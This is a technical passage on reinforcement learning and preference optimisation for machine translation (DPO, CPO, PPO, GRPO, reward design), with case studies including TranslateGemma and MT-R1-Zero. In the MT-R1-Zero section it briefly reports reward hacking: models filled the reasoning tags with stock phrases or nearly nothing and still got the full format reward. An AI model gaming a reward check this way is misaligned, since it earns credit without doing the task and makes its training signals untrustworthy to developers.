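where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, a translation that scores 2 points above another becomes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely relative to it as it was before. Calculating $Z(x)$ is impractical because it is a sum over every possible output. But rearranging the formula expresses the reward through probabilities:

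$$R(y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula for preferences uses only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. Putting the policy $p_\theta$ in the place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

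Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the better translation by 2 and lowers that of the worse one by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the difference is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

Each update raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$. The update is larger when the policy has shifted towards $y^-$, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model can degenerate without this weighting. But if the evaluator ordered a pair wrongly, the weighting gives that pair the most influence when the policy has shifted towards the translation that is actually better.

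Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, adapted the method to translation. For each of about 2,000 sentences in ten translation directions, they collected translations by a human, GPT-4 and their own model, ALMA. They averaged the scores of a large CometKiwi model and xCOMET, paired the highest-scoring translation with the lowest-scoring one, and dropped the third. The lowest-scoring translation was often good too, which they wanted so that the model would learn to avoid small flaws.

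Their loss, CPO, leaves out the starting model and adds the SFT loss on the better translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \beta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

Training therefore needs one model in memory instead of two. The first term depends only on the gap in likelihood between the two translations, so it can improve while both become less likely. The second term counteracts this drop in likelihood.

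Xu and colleagues report that the resulting model matches or surpasses GPT-4 and the winners of WMT competitions. However, their main comparison averages three reference-free metrics, two of which they had also used to select the training pairs. A later human evaluation was less favourable. For *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization*, Ramos and colleagues trained an English-to-German translation model with several methods and had two professional translators rate 200 outputs from each method on a scale of 0 to 100. Both translators gave CPO a lower average than plain SFT (59.5 against 64.5, and 53.2 against 54.2). The test covers only one model and one language pair.

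Methods such as DPO and CPO normally train on a fixed set of preference pairs. As the policy changes, the pairs contain fewer of the mistakes it currently makes. Ramos and colleagues give this as one reason PPO, which scores fresh outputs throughout training, did better in their tests.

### PPO and the value model

A reward of 24 is hard to interpret by itself, because the policy may usually do better on an easy sentence. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the policy's reward. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus this prediction. If the value model predicts 23 for the example source, the four translations have advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1.

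In PPO, the value model makes a new prediction after every token, and a formula called generalized advantage estimation combines these predictions into an advantage for each token. PPO also uses clipping, which limits how much the policy can gain from changing a token's probability within one round of updates. In RLHF, developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. A PPO run typically keeps four models loaded: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) also points out that reward models usually score only the finished output, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

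PPO's value model and clipping do not always improve translation. Ramos and colleagues compared PPO with REINFORCE, which has neither, on English-to-French translation with a sentence-level xCOMET reward. The COMET-22 scores were almost the same, at 86.03 for PPO and 86.11 for REINFORCE. When each token had its own reward, PPO did better, scoring 87.17 against REINFORCE's 86.24.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, replaces the value model's prediction with the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. For each source text, the policy generates a group of translations and the evaluator scores them. The algorithm converts the scores into advantages:

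$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm then updates the policy to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{\lvert y_i \rvert}\sum_{t=1}^{\lvert y_i \rvert}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right]$$

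$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} \qquad D_{i,t} = \frac{p_0(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log\frac{p_0(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ | The objective, as a function of the policy's parameters $\theta$ |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | Average over source texts and the groups of translations sampled for them |
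| $x$ | The source text |
| $G$ | Group size, the number of translations per source |
| $y_i$, $\lvert y_i \rvert$ | The $i$-th translation and its length in tokens |
| $y_{i,t}$, $y_{i,<t}$ | Its $t$-th token, and all the tokens before that one |
| $R_i$, $\hat{A}_i$ | The translation's reward and advantage |
| $p_\theta$ | The policy during the update |
| $p_{\text{old}}$ | The policy as it was when it generated the group |
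| $p_0$ | The starting model |
| $\rho_{i,t}$ | How far the token's probability has moved since sampling (1 means no change) |
| $\varepsilon$ | Clipping range, often 0.2 |
| $D_{i,t}$ | Estimate of the policy's distance from the starting model |
| $\beta$ | Weight of the KL penalty |

All tokens in a translation have the same advantage. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 at sampling and the clipping range $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. The objective stops rewarding increases above 0.36 if the advantage is positive, and decreases below 0.24 if it is negative. Clipping does not apply when the probability has moved in the wrong direction, so the algorithm can still correct that change. Clipping only matters when a developer makes several updates from the same samples. *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch, so the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling was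 1 at that point.

The distance $D_{i,t}$ is zero when the policy and the starting model give a token the same probability. If the policy gives it a probability of 0.4 and the starting model 0.2, $D_{i,t}$ is about 0.19.

Translation papers use different versions of this formula. *Mending the Holes* writes the ratio $\rho$ for a whole translation, which makes it the product of the token ratios. If the probability of each token in a 30-token translation rises by 1%, the product is about 1.35. That is well above the limit of 1.2 set by a clipping range of 0.2, even though each token's ratio is only 1.01. Developers should therefore check which version their software computes before copying a clipping range from a paper.

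### What the advantage formula does to small differences

The example rewards of 22, 23, 23 and 24 have a mean of 23. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Dividing by it gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (Some software divides the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4, which gives ±1.22.)

| Rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
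|---|---|---|---|
| 22, 23, 23, 24 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| 22.9, 23.0, 23.0, 23.1 | 0.071 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| 23, 23, 23, 23.001 | 0.0004 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | About 0 |
| 23, 23, 23, 23 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two groups produce identical updates, even though the score differences in the second are ten times smaller. A gap of 2 MetricX points may well reflect a real error, while a gap of 0.2 between two paraphrases probably doesn't, but GRPO still turns the smaller gap into a full-sized update. In the third group, a difference of a thousandth of a point produces the largest advantage in the table. As a policy improves and its translations become more alike, more of its groups will probably have small score differences like these.

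If all four translations get the same reward, there is no reason to prefer any of them. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all four advantages are 0. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026), only the KL term then affects the policy. Tied top scores are a particular problem with LLM judges.

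Subtracting the mean cancels anything that all the rewards for a source share. *PEGRL* (2026), which trains a model to correct draft translations, applies this to rewards for improvement over the draft. All corrections of one draft start from the same quality, so rewarding improvement is equivalent to rewarding final quality.

Subtracting the mean also gives the best of four poor translations a positive advantage. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRRM* that if the evaluator ranks a bad translation above a good one, the update can push the policy in the wrong direction.

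### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the division by the standard deviation should not be in the objective at all. It gives more weight to prompts on which the outputs score nearly the same, which they call a difficulty bias. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses only

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The second group in the table then has a tenth of the influence of the first. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that subtracting the group average is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each output with the average of the others. For the translation with reward 24, the other three average 22.67, and the difference of 1.33 is 4/3 of the Dr. GRPO advantage of 1.

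Dr. GRPO also replaces the factor $1/\lvert y_i \rvert$, which divides by the output's length, with division by the same constant for every output. Suppose two bad translations both have an advantage of −1, and one has 10 tokens and the other 40. Under GRPO, each token of the short one has a weight of −0.1 and each token of the long one has a weight of −0.025. GRPO therefore penalises long bad translations less per token than short ones.

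The evidence for Dr. GRPO comes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. The rewards came from an exact check, so the experiment did not test whether Dr. GRPO works better than GRPO with a noisy evaluator. That benefit follows from the arithmetic, but its size in translation is uncertain.

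Removing the division makes the scale of the rewards matter again. A reward on a 25-point scale produces much larger advantages than one on a scale from 0 to 1, so the developer may have to adjust the learning rate and the KL weight. Sources whose translations vary widely in reward also dominate the updates, and in multilingual training these sources may mostly belong to a few difficult languages.

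A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch contains only the first two groups in the table, its standard deviation is about 0.50. The advantages are then ±2.0 in the first group and ±0.2 in the second, which preserves the ten-to-one ratio.

Another option is to leave out uninformative groups. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this is the main difference between how GRPO and the DAPO algorithm handle the standard deviation. With a noisy evaluator, a developer could set a minimum spread, for instance by discarding groups whose best and worst rewards differ by less than 0.5 MetricX points.

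### Rescaling and combining evaluators

With a single evaluator, GRPO cancels out any linear rescaling of the scores, so the developer only has to make sure that a higher score means a better translation. The scale matters when a reward adds scores from several evaluators, because their ranges differ. MetricX runs from 0 to 25, COMETKiwi roughly from 0 to 1, and chrF from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 depending on the software.

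In *Mending the Holes*, the reward is the negated MetricX score, which ranges from −25 to 0, plus 20 times a word-alignment score from 0 to 1. The alignment score measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up, and a gain of 0.05 in it adds as much reward as one MetricX point. For example, a translation with a negated MetricX score of −2 and an alignment score of 0.80 gets a reward of 14, while one with −1 and 0.70 gets only 13, even though its MetricX score is better.

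A large penalty on one translation changes the advantages of the whole group. The same reward gives −25 to any translation in the wrong language. If a group has rewards of 14, 13.5, 13 and −25, the advantages are about 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73. Without the fourth translation, the other three would have advantages of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update therefore trains the policy to use the right language but hardly distinguishes between the three acceptable translations. This is reasonable early in training, when using the right language matters most, but a policy that often uses the wrong language will learn little else from such groups.

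When rewards are summed, each evaluator's influence depends on how much its scores vary within a group, even if all the evaluators have the same range. If MetricX rewards typically vary by 1 point and chrF by 0.02, a plain sum is almost the same as MetricX alone. Evaluators can also cancel each other out. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may barely vary, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation amplifies noise.

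*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising each reward separately within the group, adding the results, and then normalising across the batch. In the paper's example, there are two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. GRPO produces the same advantages whether the better output earns one reward or both, while GDPO produces advantages twice as large when it earns both. GDPO outperformed GRPO in the paper's experiments on tool use, mathematics and code. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO's normalisation, as Dr. GRPO does, worked less well in the tool-use test, where the model failed to learn the required format.

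GDPO's separate normalisation has a drawback for translation. If all the translations in a group have almost the same chrF score, dividing by chrF's own standard deviation makes those trivial differences count as much as a real gap in MetricX. It may be safer to choose one scaling factor per evaluator from its typical within-group spread over many batches. *SignRAG* (2026), on sign language translation, balances two rewards using a running average over recent batches, but it averages the size of the rewards instead of their spread. For rewards ranging from 22 to 24, the average size is 23 but the spread is only about 1.

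Developers can test how to weight evaluators before training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues took a human translation, four increasingly damaged versions and a nonsense sentence, and measured how well different weightings of their two evaluators ranked them. They kept equal weights as a starting point and did not compare weightings in training. Damaged sentences are probably easier to rank than a policy's own samples, so ranking them correctly is only a minimum requirement.

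Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, compared BLEU, COMETKiwi and their sum as rewards, with BLEU rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. These are the scores for their 3-billion-parameter model, from English to Chinese:

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
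| Sum of both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

Training on the sum of the two rewards gave a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone. On the other metrics, its scores fell between those from training on each reward separately. xCOMET was not part of any reward, but it belongs to the same family as COMETKiwi, so it is not a neutral measure for comparing the rewards.

Adding an evaluator to the reward does not always help. Attia and Fikri had a model translate English into another language and back, and rewarded it for recovering the original sentence. The forward translations improved by an average of 2.47 chrF++ points when the reward was chrF++ alone, 2.41 when it combined BLEU and chrF++, and 1.60 when it was BLEU alone. The comparison favours chrF++ as a reward because chrF++ was also the test measure.

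Adding rewards lets a strength in one compensate for a weakness in another, while multiplying them penalises imbalance. Scores of 0.9 and 0.9 add up to 1.8 and multiply to 0.81, while 1.0 and 0.5 add up to 1.5 and multiply to only 0.5. Multiplication requires non-negative rewards. Multiplying a MetricX reward of −2 by an alignment score of 1.0 gives −2, but multiplying it by 0.5 gives −1, so the worse alignment gets the higher reward.

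For requirements that a translation either meets or fails, a gate is simpler than a weighted sum. Feng and colleagues give an output in the wrong format a reward of −3 and don't score its translation. Other outputs get 1 plus the metric score. The *GDPO* experiments suggest that gates also work better than large weights when one goal is much easier than another. A model trained on a weighted sum may concentrate on the easy goal even if its weight is low, whereas a gated model earns the easy reward only if it reaches a set score on the hard goal.

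### Group size

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparisons within the group. Published settings still vary widely:

| Source | Task | Outputs per prompt | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | Mathematics | 64 | 0.04 |
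| *Mending the Holes* | Translation, many languages | 8 | 0.01 |
| Feng and colleagues | Translation, English and Chinese | 8 | 0 |
| Attia and Fikri | Translation, mostly low-resource languages | 4 | 0.04 |

A larger group gives a better estimate of the policy's average performance on a source. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the group average is typically off by 0.5 with four samples, 0.35 with eight and 0.125 with 64. A larger group is also more likely to contain at least one good translation of a difficult sentence, and GRPO then reinforces that translation more strongly. When one translation in a group of $G$ scores higher than the rest and the rest tie, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or 1.7 with four samples, 2.6 with eight and 7.9 with 64. If it scores higher only because of a flaw in the evaluator, GRPO reinforces the flaw just as strongly.

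The compute needed for generating and scoring grows in proportion to the group size. Eight samples for each of 1,000 sources take about as much compute as 64 samples for each of 125. Eight is a sensible default for translation, because the policy usually produces a usable translation on the first attempt. A developer who finds that most groups have tied or nearly tied rewards can also raise the sampling temperature to make the outputs more varied. Attia and Fikri used a temperature of 1.8 with their groups of four, while the two projects with groups of eight used 1.0.

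### Sentence-level and token-level rewards

A sentence-level reward gives every word of a translation the same training signal. Suppose a model outputs "On Monday the fire could be brought to a stop ." when "On Monday" has no basis in the source. A negative advantage lowers the probability of "the fire" as much as that of "On Monday". Over many samples, differences in score can show which words cause low scores, but this takes longer for long texts.

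Ramos and colleagues used the error spans that xCOMET marks to give each word its own reward. A table of weights, which they call a severity map, converts each label into a number. If a word consists of several tokens, all of them get the same reward. For the sentence above, the standard MQM weights and the researchers' own map would give:

| Words | Label | MQM weights | Gradual map |
|---|---|---|---|
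| "On Monday" | Major error | −5 | 2 |
| "the fire" | Correct | 0 | 8 |
| "could be brought to a stop" | Minor error | −1 | 4 |

The choice of map made a large difference. On English to French, SFT reached a COMET-22 score of 86.01. Further training with the MQM weights left it at 85.97, while the gradual map raised it to 87.17. The researchers attribute the gain to smoother steps between rewards, since the MQM weights subtract 25 points for a critical error. The gradual map gives even a critical error 1 point, so a longer translation can receive more total reward. They argue that PPO's clipping helps limit this effect.

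They also compared the two kinds of reward on WMT's 2018 test set for English to German, using PPO and xCOMET's error marks in both cases:

| Training | BLEU | COMET-22 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 43.07 | 87.18 | 94.97 |
| Sentence-level reward | 43.03 | 87.10 | 95.50 |
| Token-level reward | 42.63 | 88.27 | 96.18 |

The sentence-level reward left COMET-22 scores almost unchanged, while the token-level reward raised them by more than a point over SFT. BLEU fell slightly. Human ratings showed no such gain, and they are more informative here because xCOMET provided the reward and COMET-22 is closely related to it. The two translators gave the token-level model averages of 66.9 and 56.1, compared with 66.8 and 57.6 for a model trained on xCOMET's ordinary sentence score.

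The results were better on WMT's 2024 texts, which are longer. BLEU also rose on these texts, from 45.14 after SFT to 46.92 with token-level rewards for the stronger of the two dedicated translation models. Human raters gave that model an average of 82.6, 2.3 points higher than with sentence-level rewards, and the lead was larger on longer texts. This fits the idea that token-level rewards help most when a single score would have to cover many words. On English to French, chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07 while BLEU rose by about a point, which is puzzling because both measure overlap with the reference.

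Token-level rewards are still in use in 2026. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes how Google added token-level advantages from AutoMQM to sentence-level advantages from MetricX. Combining them makes sense because an omission leaves no word to mark down. If a policy drops a clause and translates the rest perfectly, every word in the translation can get full marks, and only the sentence-level score can penalise the missing content.

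## Training pipelines built on translation metrics

Google released TranslateGemma in January 2026, in sizes of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. According to Google's announcement, the smallest model suits phones, the middle one runs on laptops and the largest fits on a single data-centre chip. MetricX influenced every stage from data selection to testing, so the human ratings are an important check on its scores.

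### How Google selected the training data

Google wanted up to 10,000 synthetic examples per language pair. The source texts came from MADLAD-400, a large multilingual collection of web text. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes these steps:

1. Google sampled 1 million source segments per pair, spread across different lengths.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated each segment twice, once by always picking the most likely next token and once with random sampling. MetricX-24 scored both translations without a reference.
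3. Google kept the sources for which the random sample beat the standard translation by the widest margin.
4. Gemini wrote 128 translations of each remaining source, and Google kept those with the best MetricX scores.
5. Gemini checked the results for formatting problems.

Steps 2 and 3 save a lot of computation. Generating 128 translations of each of a million sources would take 128 million translations per language pair. Generating two of each, then 128 for about 10,000 of them, takes roughly 3.3 million.

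This shortcut also favours texts whose MetricX scores vary most. A wide gap may mean that one translation is much better or that MetricX scored one of them wrongly, and choosing the widest gaps out of a million favours both cases. Step 4 makes this worse, because random errors inflate the winner's score more with 128 candidates (by up to about 2.6 standard deviations) than with 8 or 32.

Google did this for the 55 pairs in its main test set and 30 more, with both single sentences and passages of up to 512 tokens. For languages with fewer resources it used two human-translated collections, SMOL and GATITOS, which cover 123 and 170 languages.

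### Fine-tuning and the five rewards

SFT ran for 200,000 steps of 64 examples, or 12.8 million examples. About 30% of the mixture was general instruction-following data, which Google included so that the models would keep their other skills. Google left the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) unchanged because early experiments suggested that this helped with languages and scripts missing from the data.

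Reinforcement learning then used the same translation data without SMOL and GATITOS. It combined five rewards:

| Reward | What it assesses | Applies to | Scaling or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 without reference | Overall quality | Whole output | 5 minus the score |
| AutoMQM | Translation errors | Marked words | Standard MQM weights |
| chrF | Overlap with the synthetic reference | Whole output | Doubled |
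| Naturalness judge | Phrases a native speaker would not use | Marked words | Not specified |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability | Whole output | Adapted from Gemma 3's own post-training |

Google doubled chrF to bring it to roughly the same scale as the other rewards. If chrF originally ran from 0 to 1, scoring 10 points higher on the usual 100-point scale adds 0.2 to the reward, only as much as a 0.2-point improvement in MetricX.

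The naturalness judge was the policy's own base model, prompted to grade the text and ignore awkwardness that came from the source. A model grading text like its own may rate its own habits as natural, so this reward probably catches occasional slips better than habitual ones.

The algorithm adds the sentence-level and token-level advantages. If a translation has a sentence-level advantage of +0.8 and AutoMQM's marks contribute −1 to the tokens of one awkward phrase, those tokens get −0.2 and the others get +0.8. The algorithm then normalises the combined advantages across the batch.

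### Metric gains and human ratings

Google's 55-language test set, WMT24++, has English as the source in every pair. These are the average scores:

| Size | MetricX, Gemma 3 | MetricX, TranslateGemma | COMET-22, Gemma 3 | COMET-22, TranslateGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 4.04 | 3.09 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| 12B | 4.86 | 3.60 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 6.97 | 5.32 | 77.2 | 80.1 |

The largest model's MetricX score improved by between 0.44 points (German) and 2.62 points (Icelandic). The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma also beat the original Gemma 3 model more than twice its size on both metrics.

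The human evaluation covered three of these models and used literary, news and social media texts. The same person rated every model's translation of a given document, so a strict rater affected all the models equally. Lower numbers are better throughout this table:

| Language pair | MQM, Gemma 3 27B | MQM, TranslateGemma 27B | MQM, TranslateGemma 12B | MetricX, Gemma 3 27B | MetricX, TranslateGemma 27B | MetricX, TranslateGemma 12B |
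|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.60 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.11 | 3.17 | 3.47 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.43 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.92 | 4.45 | 5.36 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.07 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.68 |
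| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 | – | – | – |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 | – | – | – |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 | – | – | – |

The largest model's biggest improvements in the human ratings were in Serbian and Marathi. The 12-billion-parameter model looks much weaker in these ratings than on MetricX. It scores better than the original 27-billion-parameter model on MetricX in all seven pairs that both tests cover, but the translators rated it higher only in Italian and, by a tenth of a point, in Marathi. They rated it worse than the larger original in seven of the ten pairs they evaluated.

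Metric interference could produce this pattern, because Google trained TranslateGemma, but not the original Gemma 3, towards high MetricX scores. But the two tests used different texts, and small models may lose more on WMT's difficult 2025 material. The Serbian result is the oddest, since the 12-billion-parameter model has the best MetricX score of the three and by far the worst score from human raters. It may have written in the wrong alphabet, as some other systems did in WMT's 2025 Serbian task, but Google does not discuss the case.

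MetricX and COMET-22, which was not used as a reward, sometimes gave conflicting results. Google also had the models translate text in 264 images, a task that was not part of the additional training. On this task, the 12-billion-parameter model's MetricX error improved from 2.33 to 2.08, but its COMET-22 score worsened from 74.9 to 72.8.

### The errors in Japanese names

TranslateGemma mistranslated more names from Japanese, but Google found that it made fewer errors of other kinds. WMT24++ has no pairs into English, and Google published no MetricX score for Japanese to English, so it is unclear whether MetricX detected the problem.

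There is some evidence that metrics penalize wrong names too little. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) replaced names in reference translations with others of the same type, so that "Vicente Siso's painting" became "Pablo Picasso's painting", and scored the same machine translations against both versions. MetricX-24 gave a higher score with the altered reference in 23% of segments, and in 30% when the alteration was lightest. The test used the version of MetricX that takes a reference. TranslateGemma's training did not use that version, so the evidence is only indirect.

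chrF did far worse in the same test, with higher scores for 98% of segments. But the average increase was 43 points, which is too much for a few changed names to explain. The altered references probably differed from the originals in other ways too.

Google reports no scores for the models after SFT alone, so it is unclear whether the errors in names, or any of the gains in the tables, came from Gemini's synthetic translations or from reinforcement learning.

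### A Japanese–English pipeline with MetricX

*CAT-Translate* (Jinnai, 2026) describes models of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters that translate only between Japanese and English. Most of the training data is synthetic, generated by OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. After two rounds of SFT, Jinnai applied a version of GRPO that normalises each metric separately. The reward was MetricX-24 plus BLEU at a tenth of the weight, minus penalties for unusual formatting or length.

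Jinnai compared the models with TranslateGemma on business conversations, court proceedings, and medical, financial and patent texts. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.7 BLEU, against 32.2 for TranslateGemma 12B. M-Prometheus, an LLM judge that scores from 1 to 5, gave TranslateGemma a higher score, 4.26 against 4.08.

The BLEU comparison favours Jinnai's model because BLEU was part of its reward. The judge has problems too. It gave full marks to another model's translation of a medical sentence, even though the translation changed the drug fludrocortisone to dexamethasone and came with a long explanatory note. Without human ratings, it is unclear which model translates these texts better.

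### MT-R1-Zero

Feng and colleagues skipped SFT entirely. They started from Qwen2.5 models that had learned only from general text, and asked them to write out their reasoning and then a translation, each between its own tags. Training used 13,130 examples between English and Chinese from WMT's competitions of 2017 to 2020, and took about 13 hours on four GPUs. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

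| Direction | Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| English–Chinese | BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| English–Chinese | COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| English–Chinese | Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |
| Chinese–English | None | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| Chinese–English | BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| Chinese–English | COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
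| Chinese–English | Sum of both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |

Training on BLEU lowered the scores from both learned metrics for Chinese-to-English translation, and training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU in both directions. Training on the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi raised all three scores.

In English-to-Chinese translation, training on COMETKiwi raised the 3-billion-parameter model's BLEU by about 8 points and lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's by 8, leaving both at 23 to 24. The smaller model probably started with many plain mistakes, and fixing those improves any reasonable metric. The larger model had fewer to fix, so more of its training went into moving its wording away from the references. It is unclear from the metrics whether readers would mind this change, and Feng and colleagues did not run a human evaluation.

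The choice of reward also affected languages outside the training data. In English-to-Japanese translation, the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 63.74 on xCOMET. The model trained with COMETKiwi as the reward scored 71.95, and the one trained with BLEU scored 60.65.

Unlike Google, Feng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the same language pairs. For English to Chinese, SFT reached an xCOMET score of 74.29 and reinforcement learning 76.36. For English to Japanese, the scores were 65.39 and 68.49. A version that wrote no reasoning did about as well (76.03 and 68.77), so the reasoning seems to add little. The comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning because xCOMET is closely related to the reward.

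The requirement to show reasoning also led to mild reward hacking. Llama 3.1 and the Tower family of translation models often put stock phrases or almost nothing between the reasoning tags. These outputs still earned the full format reward because the program checked only that the tags were in place.

### Quality estimation as the only reward

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, an open model for about 200 languages. It is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the source text and another generates the translation. Such models are much smaller than most language models and remain common in commercial translation.

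The team's reward averaged the scores from COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures similarity in meaning by comparing vectors. For each language, they trained on 997 English sentences with 12 candidate translations each. They trained only a small set of added weights, which kept memory use to about 4 GB for the smaller model.

They also ran SFT on the same sentences with human translations. The table shows changes from the original 600-million-parameter model:

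| Target language | chrF++, SFT | chrF++, QE reward | COMET-22, SFT | COMET-22, QE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +5.67 | +5.07 | +0.100 | +0.092 |
| Basque | +2.48 | +2.93 | +0.011 | +0.012 |
| Tibetan | +2.85 | +3.01 | +0.068 | +0.004 |
| Yoruba | +1.56 | +0.97 | −0.022 | +0.004 |
| Japanese | +1.46 | +0.86 | +0.006 | +0.018 |
| Arabic | +1.27 | +0.10 | +0.006 | 0.000 |

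SFT raised chrF++ more than the QE reward did in ten of the 13 languages, but the QE reward came close in several of them without using any human translations. Part of the gain in Traditional Chinese may come from correcting NLLB-200's known tendency to confuse it with Simplified Chinese.

The Tibetan results show that the method can be fragile. When the team deliberately damaged Tibetan translations, COMETKiwi scores barely correlated with the amount of damage (an absolute correlation of 0.12, against 0.89 for LaBSE), so half of the reward was close to noise. After 10,000 steps of training on news sentences, the Tibetan chrF++ score fell below 2. The team attributes this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which became tiny as the rewards converged. Stopping at the best checkpoint preserved a gain of 2.47 points. However, developers need a reliable way to identify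 that checkpoint, and this is hardest to find for the languages that most need the method.

Some of the team's explanations don't fit their data. They conclude that gains tend to be largest where the original model is weakest. But when they leave out Traditional Chinese, the correlation between a language's starting score and its gain is +0.67 for the larger model, so languages with higher starting scores tended to gain more. They also attribute the poor result in Arabic partly to COMETKiwi's trouble with Arabic word forms, yet the combined reward ranked damaged translations more accurately in Arabic than in any other language.

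### Translating there and back

Attia and Fikri's round-trip method doesn't need an evaluator that handles the target language, because its chrF++ reward compares only the reconstructed English with the original. They also used NLLB-200. Each source sentence is translated four times, and each translation is translated back four times, which produces 16 reconstructions.

They trained on 6,000 English sentences and tested the translations out of English against human references. For comparison, they used back-translation, a standard method in which a model translates text from the target language into English and then trains on the resulting pairs in the opposite direction. The figures are chrF++ scores for the 600-million-parameter model:

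| Target language | Before training | Round-trip reward | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 27.34 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 23.57 |
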